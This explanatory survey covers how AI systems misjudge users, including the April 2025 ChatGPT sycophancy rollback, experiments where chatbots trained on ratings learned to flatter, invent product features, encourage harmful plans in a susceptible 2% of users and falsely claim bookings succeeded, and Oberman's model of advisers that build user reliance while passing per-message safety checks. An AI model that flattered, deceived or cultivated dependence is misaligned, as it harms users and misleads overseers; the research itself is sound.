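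The problem gets worse as the plan gets longer. Suppose the wrong model gives the boring task a 99% probability each day. By Bayes' rule, the right model ends up more probable only if it gives the person's actual behaviour an average probability of more than about 94.6% a day. If the goal takes 1,000 days and the wrong model gives the boring task 99.9%, the right model needs about 99.2%. A robot that settles on the wrong model will expect the person to continue the boring task even when a short cut to the goal appears, and might try to help them continue it.

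Steinhardt and Evans also simulated inferences about Alice, who cares about a task but puts it off until the last of nine days. One model treated her as planning rationally, apart from random errors. After six days, it gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. When she finally did it, that probability only returned to about where it had started, because the model treated the whole episode as random behaviour. A model that allowed for procrastination never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

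### Guarantees for a person and an assistant who learn together

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine assistant share a goal that only the person knows. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for a repeated version of this game. In each round, the person has a preference and takes an action, such as pressing a button. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, which the assistant can see.

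Their measure of success is *assistance regret*. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight, one that tells the person which action to take for each preference and one that tells the assistant how to respond to each action. The algorithms compete with a fraction of this benchmark:

regret = (1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best pair of rules) − (reward earned)

The fraction 1 − 1/e is about 63%. If the person has only a few buttons, the pair must find a few responses that together satisfy as many preferences as possible. This is a version of a well-known hard problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

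Regret by this measure grows no faster than about T^(3/4), or √T if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, so the average shortfall per round from the 63% target goes to zero. But the loss compared with the full benchmark can still grow linearly with T. If the best pair of rules would earn 900,000 over a million rounds, the target is about 569,000, so a loss of about 331,000 is consistent with the guarantee.

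The person's algorithm uses past preferences to plan for both partners, and it rarely changes the plan. The assistant learns separately for each button which response brings the most reward, and adapts when the plan changes. If the two share a code, the person can announce a new plan, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it by trial and error.

This assistant doesn't need a model of human error, so it avoids many of the mistakes described above. But it has to observe the reward, which the order-taking robot was trying to infer. The guarantee also depends on the person following the algorithm's instructions, instead of on assumptions about how people behave.

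Preferences can change in any way from round to round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. The person who likes coffee on Sundays meets this condition. An assistant that saw the reward could learn to bring coffee when the person orders it, whatever the day.

The guarantee doesn't extend to preferences that react to what the assistant does. Suppose there are three drinks but only two buttons, and the reward is 1 if the assistant brings the drink the person wants and 0 otherwise. If one button usually brings tea and the other usually brings coffee, neither can bring juice more than half the time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, whatever the person and the assistant do, they will get some drink right at most half the time. An opponent who knows their past behaviour can make such a drink the preferred one in each round, so they earn at most T/2 on average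 over T rounds. In hindsight, a fixed code for the two most frequent drinks would have earned at least 2T/3. The loss against the full benchmark is therefore at least T/6, or about 167,000 over a million rounds.

With two buttons, this example doesn't rule out the weaker 63% target, because 63% of two-thirds is about 42%, and the partners might earn half. With four buttons and five drinks, the target rises to 63% of four-fifths, or just over half, and the partners must fall short of it by an amount that grows linearly.

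The proof assumes an opponent who picks the worst preference in every round. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who slowly comes to like whatever the assistant brings, because their preferences also depend on the assistant's choices. Such a person is much less hostile than the opponent, though, and might even make the assistant's job easier.

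## The ChatGPT update that learned from thumbs-up ratings

The assistant in those guarantees can observe its reward. A company that runs a chatbot usually can't observe whether an answer helped, because the results come later and mostly outside the conversation, but it can see whether the user clicked a thumbs-up. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained using these clicks, then withdrew it within days because the chatbot had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when this was bad for them.

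### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes replies, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

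The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

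OpenAI's "early assessment" is that a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial, weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

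An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. The main signal scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and the other signals score the flattering reply 0.3 higher. If the other signals have a combined weight w and the main signal has the rest, flattery wins when

0.3w > 0.2(1 − w),

or w > 0.4. Three changes that each moved 15% of the weight away from the main signal would be harmless separately. Together they would raise w to 0.45, and the model would learn to flatter.

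### Why good test results proved little

Before launch, the update's results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. They also looked good in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and examined their ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and use of the chatbot. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

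The wrong user model was the assumption that approval now measures benefit later. Approval also depends on how pleasant a reply is to read:

approval = benefit + immediate appeal

An update can raise approval by raising either term, and the ratings in the A/B test measured only their sum. A larger test would have measured the sum more precisely without separating the terms. Training had already pushed the model towards replies that users would approve of, so good ratings were likely whether or not users were better off. Usage patterns don't show whether users were better off either, since people may spend more time with a chatbot that flatters them, as they do with a feed that is hard to stop scrolling. The offline evaluations didn't depend on approval, but they didn't test for sycophancy, so the main warning was the testers' unease.

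In its first report, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In the second, it promised to add sycophancy tests, take hands-on testing more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. This last promise matters most here because it allows other evidence to override user approval.

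### Rating the advice after seeing the result

A company could also ask for ratings later, when users know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a faster version that simulates the outcome instead of waiting for it. In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features and prices of three products, while the shopper has to ask about them. Buying nothing is worth 0 and buying an unsuitable product −1. A suitable purchase is worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible value is 1.

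The researchers trained small language models as chatbots and used a larger one to play the shopper. When the shopper rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but the true value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the shopper instead made a decision and saw a simulated outcome before rating the chatbot, both satisfaction and true value rose.

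To see why the timing of the rating matters, suppose a television has a 20% chance of being suitable, and that a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. The chatbot convinces the shopper that the chance is 90%. The shopper then expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and gives a high rating, but the true expected value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Candid advice to buy nothing would be worth 0. An immediate rating therefore rewards the chatbot for raising the shopper's expectations. Basing the rating on a simulated outcome removes this reward, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

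The simulation can help even if it is inaccurate. If it estimated a 40% chance that the purchase would be suitable, the purchase would score −0.2 on average, and training would still favour the candid advice. At 60%, the purchase would score 0.2, and training would favour the bad recommendation. The chatbot can't raise its score by exaggerating, but errors in the simulation can still teach it to give bad advice.

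Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each one:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from whether buyers kept the product | 64% | 23% |

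An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference between the chatbots, since a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The later ratings differed by more than a point.

Shopping is a favourable case for this method because people found out within minutes whether a product met a requirement the researchers had given them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may never find out so clearly whether the advice was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. The method also reduced sycophancy only slightly outside shopping. On one benchmark, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the model trained with hindsight 0.667.

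### Manipulating 2% of users

Average ratings can also hide harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users tempted by something harmful, such as drug use, approved of replies that encouraged them. In another, users tended to disapprove if the chatbot admitted failing to book their ticket. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging the tempted users and falsely telling some of those who wanted tickets that their booking had gone through, even though it had already been through safety training.

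The researchers then repeated the first setting with only 2% of users susceptible in this way and the other 98% rewarding sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the susceptible users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the background information didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

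Suppose encouragement raises approval by 0.5 among the 2% of users who are susceptible and lowers it by 0.5 among the rest. Encouraging everyone would change average approval by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48, so training would penalise it. Encouraging only the susceptible users would raise the average by 0.01, and training would favour even this small gain because nothing in the ratings offsets it.

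After training with 2% of users susceptible, the chatbot scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The test questions probably lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Reading real conversations from a random sample of 100 users would be more revealing. The sample would include at least one susceptible user 87% of the time, although the reviewer would still have to recognise the harm.

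Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could give false reassurance. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of making them.

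Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the settings are unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a small share of real users gives feedback like this. They also trained over as many as ten steps of conversation instead of one or two, but this was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

### Sycophancy as a stable mistake

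In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot became very good at predicting who would approve of what. The designers wrongly assumed that approval measured benefit. *Epistemic Traps* offers a different explanation, in which the chatbot itself has a wrong model of approval.

In the paper's model, a user states something false and the chatbot either agrees or corrects them. Users approve of agreement with probability a and of correction with probability c. The chatbot has a one-number user model:

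P(approval | agree) = θ

P(approval | correct) = 1 − θ

The chatbot therefore treats any evidence that users like agreement as evidence that they dislike correction, and cannot represent users who like both. If it agrees in a share s of its replies, the best-fitting value is

θ = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − c).

It prefers to agree when θ is above ½.

Suppose users approve of 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections. A chatbot that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6, so it expects users to approve of only 40% of corrections and keeps agreeing. One that always corrects people estimates θ at 0.2 and keeps correcting them. Both behaviors are Berk–Nash equilibria. The agreeing chatbot gets 0.2 fewer approvals per reply than the correcting one, or 200,000 fewer over a million replies. It would switch to correcting only if agreements fell below 75% of its past replies.

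The outcome depends on whether each approval rate is above or below one half:

| Approval of agreement | Approval of correction | Chatbot with the one-number model | Chatbot with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| above ½ | below ½ | agrees | agrees |
| below ½ | above ½ | corrects | corrects |
| above ½ | above ½ | can settle on either | does whichever users approve of more |
| below ½ | below ½ | keeps switching | does whichever users approve of more |

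According to the theory, a designer who wants an honest chatbot therefore needs users to approve of correction more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. It isn't enough for correction to be more rewarding than agreement.

The boundary at one half comes from the assumption that the two approval rates add up to 1. If the chatbot assumed that they added up to 1.4, always agreeing would be stable only if users approved of more than 70% of agreements. A total of 1 would be natural if users compared the two replies directly, because one wins whenever the other loses, but then the true rates would also add up to 1 and the chatbot's model could be correct. When users rate replies separately, a chatbot has no obvious reason to make this assumption. *Epistemic Traps* presents it as a simple example to represent many possible errors.

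The theory also isn't needed to explain why a chatbot would flatter people who reward flattery. Even a chatbot with a perfectly accurate model of approval will agree with users if they approve of agreement more than correction. OpenAI's account of the April update suggests this explanation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also looks for the cause in training on human preferences, and proposes a correction that prevents this training from increasing agreement with users' views while otherwise changing the result as little as possible.

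*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two replies doesn't separate "better" from "more agreeable". This is plausible if the additional data is of the same kind, but the shopping experiment suggests that preferences can be much more informative when people express them after learning the outcome.

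### The tests on six language models

*Epistemic Traps* tested the theory on six models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each model saw false claims, such as that the earth is flat, and chose either AGREE or CORRECT. It was instructed to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score", which was 1 with a fixed probability for each choice and 0 otherwise. The experiment covered 100 combinations of the two probabilities, with ten runs of 50 choices for each.

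The results broadly matched the table. When only one of correcting the user or agreeing was well rewarded, the models mostly did that. When both were well rewarded, different runs often ended differently. The models switched between the two most often when both were poorly rewarded. The paper claims that this evidence "definitively rules out standard equilibrium models", in which the learner's beliefs are correct.

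That claim is too strong. The models were not trained during the experiment, and each was given only its last ten choices and scores. A simple rule that repeats a choice after a 1 and switches after a 0 would produce a similar pattern without any model of users. It would switch in 80% of rounds if both choices succeeded 20% of the time, but in only 20% of rounds if both succeeded 80% of the time, so in the second case a run could spend most of its last ten rounds on either choice.

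Language models also explore too little in tasks that have nothing to do with approval. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes how they tend to exploit known rewards, and *Failing to Explore* (2026) finds that they often commit early to an inferior solution. A learner that explores too little can get stuck on an inferior solution even if its hypothesis class contains the truth. The names of the choices may matter too, since *Semantic Bandits* (2026) finds that informative names make language models explore less.

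A better test would use neutral names and ask each model to predict the score for the choice it had not been making. If the theory is right, the predicted score for correction should fall after a run of successful agreements. If the model only explores too little, there would be no reason for it to fall.

A second experiment gave the models a choice between reporting a security weakness for 10 points and exploiting it. Exploiting it earned 100 points, or −100 if the model was caught, so reporting was better once the risk of being caught exceeded 45%. Some models received a prompt stating that they estimated this risk at below 10% and "rarely update this belief, even after failures". They almost always exploited the weakness, even when the actual risk was close to 100%. Models whose prompt put their estimate above 90% almost always reported the weakness, even when there was no risk and exploiting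 it would have earned 90 more points.

*Epistemic Traps* concludes that shaping a model's beliefs is a "deterministic pathway to alignment". But the prompts dictated the beliefs, and one of them told the model to disregard evidence, so the experiment mainly shows that language models follow such instructions. It does not show that designers could train the same beliefs into a model, or that trained beliefs would be equally resistant to evidence.

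### What laboratories have measured since

Later in 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI also appears to have reduced sycophancy on offline tests. Wizwand's benchmark listing *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* gives prevalence scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons before answering.

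OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a related test of whether the model avoids encouraging emotional reliance in users under 18. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test uses deliberately difficult examples, so its scores don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Tests like these can catch a known fault before launch, which OpenAI could not do in April 2025, but they don't measure whether people are better off months later.

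*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, provides evidence from real ratings. It used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, the chatbot might confirm a theory of persecution or write an entire personal message for the user to send. All three kinds of conversation had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

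Some conversations contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its value judgments, and these users often expressed regret, but ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. We can't tell from the data how the same people would have rated a different reply, and people who choose to rate conversations may be unusual.

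Sharma and colleagues also examined a *preference model*, which predicts human preferences and supplies a reward signal for training. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, then used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. Training on this signal might therefore not make the problem worse, but it probably wouldn't fix it.

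They recommend research on training methods that use long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. Asking users for a later rating would help with messages they regret sending, but less with false beliefs, because a user who still holds the belief has no reason to lower the rating.

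## An adviser whose users rely on it more over time

A test before launch measures how people respond to a chatbot that is new to them. If they check every answer in the first week and hardly any after a year, the same bad advice can do more harm later, and the test result no longer describes the system's effect. The testers have a wrong model of the users because they assume that the weight people give to advice stays fixed.

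*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) works out what happens if that weight grows with use. The paper responds to an old proposal in AI safety, called *boxing*, to make a powerful system safe by only letting it answer questions. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, but the driver has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

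### Reliance that grows and fades

Let s be a user's *reliance*, the share of their behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the user does what the adviser recommends with probability s, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes to

new s = (1 − f)s + g(1 − s).

f is the share of reliance that fades in a round, and g is how strongly the latest message builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high g, and a plain answer has a g of 0. 1 − s is the room left for growth. An adviser that builds reliance in every round moves it toward g/(g + f), which Oberman compares to a performatively stable prediction. If g and f are both 0.01, this level is one half. If f is 0, reliance approaches 1.

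Oberman calls this model a caricature. It uses one number for a person's reliance on all kinds of advice, although someone may follow an assistant's driving directions and ignore its financial tips. In the model, the growth of reliance depends on the style of the messages, not on whether the advice is good. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.

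### When building reliance pays

Suppose that training rewards the adviser for approval, as it partly did for ChatGPT in April 2025, and that

approval = quality of the message + a × s.

The second term is there because a user who already relies on the adviser questions its answers less and rates them higher. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it costs c in approval when the adviser sends it. The message raises reliance by g(1 − s) in the next round, and a share 1 − f of that increase survives each round after that. With a discount factor γ, the extra approval is worth

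a × g(1 − s) × (γ + γ²(1 − f) + γ³(1 − f)² + …) = a × g(1 − s) × γ / (1 − γ(1 − f)).

Building reliance pays if this exceeds c. For a user who starts with no reliance, the condition becomes

γ > c / (a × g + c(1 − f)).

In Oberman's example, a = 1, c = 0.1, g = 0.01 and reliance does not fade, so the threshold for γ is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.9, a message that builds reliance lowers the adviser's immediate reward by 0.1 and adds 0.09 in discounted future reward, so the adviser does best to give plain answers forever. At γ = 0.95, the same message adds 0.19, which is more than the 0.1 lost.

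Each further message adds less, because less room is left. If nothing fades, Oberman proves that the best policy is to build reliance from the start and stop for good once it reaches

s = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (a × g × γ).

Suppose a student chooses in each round between working through an exercise, which they value at 1, and reading the solution, which they value at 0. Alone, the student would always do the exercise. The adviser always recommends the solution, so the student's average loss per round equals s.

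| Discount factor | Messages that build reliance | Level at which building stops | Student's loss over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | never starts | 0 |
| 0.95 | 64 | 0.47 | about 460 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 0.90 | about 830 |
| 0.999 | 459 | 0.99 | about 900 |

The approval weights are the same in every row, and only the adviser's patience differs. Once building stops, the loss continues at the same rate, so the total grows linearly with time.

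These losses are calculated for the worst possible advice. If the adviser always recommended what the student would have chosen anyway, the student would lose nothing even at a reliance of 0.90. Oberman still counts this as a loss of control, because the student could not resist if the recommendations changed.

If a tenth of reliance faded each round, the threshold in this example would rise to 1, and the adviser would never gain by building reliance. The threshold also depends heavily on c, the approval lost by sending a message that builds reliance instead of a plain answer. If both get the same approval, c is zero, and even an adviser that gives future approval very little weight gains by building reliance. This may be the more realistic case, given the high ratings for potentially harmful conversations in the study by Sharma and colleagues. Ratings of single replies could then train a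 chatbot to build reliance, without any long-term planning.

### What a check at launch leaves out

The safety check in Oberman's model tests whether any single message can shift the user's behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. No message can, because the user follows advice in only a share s of cases. The adviser therefore passes at launch, when s is near zero, and in every later round as s rises. A monitor that flags messages for changing what the user does can also miss the rise in reliance, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the user was already going to do.

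If reliance stayed at a launch value of 0.001, the student would lose about 1 over a thousand rounds, and the launch measurement would predict the loss well. When reliance can grow, that measurement gives almost no information about the eventual loss. Suppose a regulator wants the student never to lose more than 0.95 per round. An adviser with a discount factor of 0.996 eventually exceeds that limit, even if reliance at launch was exactly zero. Oberman proves that the same holds for any limit below 1 if the adviser is patient enough.

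The theorem rules out only guarantees that ignore the horizon. If testers knew that no message could close more than 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance, they could promise that reliance would stay below 64% for the first 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the same calculation gives a bound above 99.99%. Testers would need to know the highest possible growth rate as well as current reliance, and the growth rate is harder to measure at launch because it shows up only over repeated use.

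### Caps and resets

Oberman analyses two safeguards that act on reliance. One is a *cap*, a limit on reliance that holds whatever happens in the conversations. A hospital could impose something like it by making doctors decide 30% of cases without seeing the software's advice, so at most 70% of decisions could follow it.

With a cap of 0.1, the student loses at most 0.1 per round, however patient the adviser is. The guarantee is weaker when one bad decision can affect many later rounds. If each round is worth at most 1, the total value at stake is at most 1/(1 − γ), and a cap of k limits the loss in what the user can still secure to k/(1 − γ)². A cap of 0.01 therefore limits the loss to 4 out of 20 at γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.99 the user could lose all 100.

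A cap on reliance also can't reverse what has already happened. Suppose an adviser urges someone every day to leave a profession they can't rejoin, and a cap holds the chance that they follow the advice at 1% each day. The chance that they have left within a year is still 97%. A cap also doesn't remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance. If building reliance benefits the adviser without a cap, it still does until reliance reaches the cap.

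The other safeguard is a *reset*, which wipes the adviser's memory every few rounds and, in the model, returns reliance to its starting level. This can remove the incentive to build reliance, because the adviser then benefits from the added reliance only until the session ends at the next reset. At γ = 0.95, an adviser that sends a reliance-building message in the first round of a 15-round session loses 0.1 and gains 0.097, so it has no incentive to send the message. In a 16-round session it gains 0.102, which is enough to restore the incentive.

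The change at 16 rounds is small because the adviser gains from sending only one message that builds reliance, which raises reliance to 1%. In a 100-round session it would send 54, and reliance would reach 42%. More patient advisers can gain from these messages in shorter sessions, but not in sessions of 11 rounds or fewer. Each message returns at most 0.01 in each later round, so in sessions that short it can't make up for what the adviser loses by sending it, at any discount factor below 1.

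A reset does not limit reliance within a session. If each message could close a fifth of the remaining gap to full reliance, reliance could reach 96% by the last of 15 rounds. A user who trusts the adviser from the start may also return to a high level after every reset. Like a cap, a reset can't undo decisions the user has already made.

Both safeguards make a good adviser less useful. Suppose someone makes the right choice 60% of the time alone and 90% of the time when they follow the advice. Full reliance would raise their success rate by 30 percentage points, but capping reliance at 0.1 would raise it by only 3. A reset erases the user's history, and an adviser may be unable to give good advice without it. Neither safeguard restores skills that users lose through lack of practice, and Oberman's results don't account for this loss.

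Oberman also points out that the people who set a cap may themselves rely on advisers. The guarantee holds only if the cap is independent of the conversations, which may be hard to ensure across a whole society.

### Does wiping the memory reset the user?

The results on resets depend on the assumption that wiping the adviser's memory also restores the user's independence. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this in *Tailored to you*. They asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's used a profile from a survey, and the third's started afresh each day.

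In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, found it more useful and became more willing to take its advice. The increases were small, about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations per session. People's attitudes carried over from one session to the next even when the chatbot kept no memory of them, and feelings of closeness grew no faster with the chatbot that did. The study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from the order of the topics or from answering the same questions every day.

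Wiping the adviser's memory can remove whatever it has learned about influencing a particular user. But lowering the user's reliance again would probably also require a break from use, and nobody yet knows how long the break would need to be.

### Evidence that reliance grows

Other studies have followed people for longer. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a 28-day experiment, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, preference for talking about personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and preference for talking about them with an AI rose by 11.6%. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), the measured rate of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over a month, while people's independent thinking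 stayed around 7%.

The style of the replies also seems to matter, as assumed in the model. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 people were given a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to seek advice from AI as from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral chatbot. However, this difference appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a quick rise to a level where growth and fading balance than like the slow accumulation in Oberman's example.

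The evidence on approval is less favourable to the model. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for more than a year. Their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, but both their positive and negative attitudes towards AI declined. If reliance doesn't raise approval, the coefficient a is zero and an adviser rewarded by approval gains nothing by increasing reliance. However, general attitudes towards AI may not match ratings of particular answers, and the model assumes only that reliance raises those ratings.

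Data from real use cover far more people but don't follow them individually. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and the same was true for value judgments and for actions. Moderate or severe cases were more common when users showed signs of depending on the chatbot. Among conversations that users had rated, such cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause of this rise is unclear. The kind of people who send ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

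None of these studies measures s, the share of behaviour that follows the advice. Researchers could measure it by giving users an occasional bad suggestion and recording how often they accept it in the first week and again after a year. Akbulut and colleagues used a similar task, which counted how many impossible suggestions people accepted from an AI. The chatbot's memory made no significant difference, but they ran the task only once, on the last day, so the result can't show whether reliance had grown.

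### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company might use a familiar chatbot to change people's opinions without telling them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters in three American states. The participants first used a custom chatbot for four weeks, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used the same chatbot without these instructions, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

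The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a broader three-question index, the effects were 0.36 standard deviations for the open conversation and 0.034 for the covert persuasion, the latter barely statistically significant. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the covert effect over the eight weeks.

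One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added an economics story and conversation starters to create more chances. But this does not explain the whole difference. Adjusting for the people who never encountered the arguments doubled the estimated effect, but only to 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered the most chances heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

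People can rely on an assistant without being persuaded by it. Someone may let it plan all their meals and journeys, for example, without changing their mind about basic income. Oberman's model holds people's goals fixed, with changes in them left to future work, so this experiment does not test the model's equation for reliance. It does show that covert arguments are not necessarily persuasive, even after people have used an assistant for weeks. However, the instructions were deliberately restrained and participants knew they were in a study, so a company determined to persuade its users might have more effect.

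The experiment also suggests that trying to influence users may drive some of them away, which can't happen in Oberman's model. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations, although they sent about as many messages as the control group during the eight weeks. At γ = 0.95, if a plain answer is worth 1, the first message that builds reliance has a net gain of 0.09, while losing the user means losing about 19 in future approval. The gain disappears if the message raises the chance of leaving by half a percentage point. Flattery may not drive people away as political arguments do, so the risk of losing users could be the weakest deterrent against the messages that build reliance best.

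### People who learn from the advice

Repeated advice can also teach people to decide better. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from medical tests while an algorithm chooses which tests to run. The algorithm knows how much weight each result deserves. The doctor uses their own weights, which move towards the true ones each time they use a test. If the results are independent and on a common scale, and the doctor is right about the average patient, the expected squared error is

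the sum of (true weight)² over unused tests + the sum of (true weight − doctor's weight)² over used tests.

Suppose the true weights of three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. For a single patient, the algorithm should leave out the first test, although it is the most informative, because the doctor would overreact to it. The error is then 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 with all three tests. But if the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, using all three brings the error to zero from the second patient on, while leaving out the first test keeps it at 0.09. Using all three therefore gives a lower total error after three patients if they all count equally, or at any discount factor above 0.64.

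Patience therefore has the opposite effect here from the one in Oberman's model. Noti and colleagues prove that a more patient algorithm chooses more informative tests, which improve the doctor's understanding. The effects differ because this algorithm is optimized for accurate decisions and Oberman's adviser for approval.

The algorithm can still misjudge the doctor. Suppose each use of a test halves the error in the doctor's weight, but the algorithm assumes that it removes only a tenth. At discount factors between about 0.70 and 0.90, the algorithm wrongly leaves out the first test. Noti and colleagues bound the cost of such a mistake. Let φ(t) be the share of the doctor's initial squared error that remains after t uses, and let

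D = 1 + γφ(1) + γ²φ(2) + …

For each test that the algorithm wrongly includes or leaves out, the discounted loss is at most the algorithm's error in D times the doctor's initial squared error. At γ = 0.8, this bound is 0.40 and the actual loss is 0.14. A discounted total is always finite, so the long-run guarantee depends on how the bound behaves as γ approaches 1. Here it stays below 1, because the doctor's early mistakes fade with practice however long the horizon is. If the algorithm is instead wrong about the true weights, the doctor's learning does not correct it, and the bound on the loss grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

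Discounting can also hide a lasting loss. At γ = 0.8, the algorithm that underestimates the doctor never orders the first test, which adds 0.09 to the error for every later patient. It therefore gets no data on how quickly the doctor would have learned to use the test, and so cannot correct its mistake.

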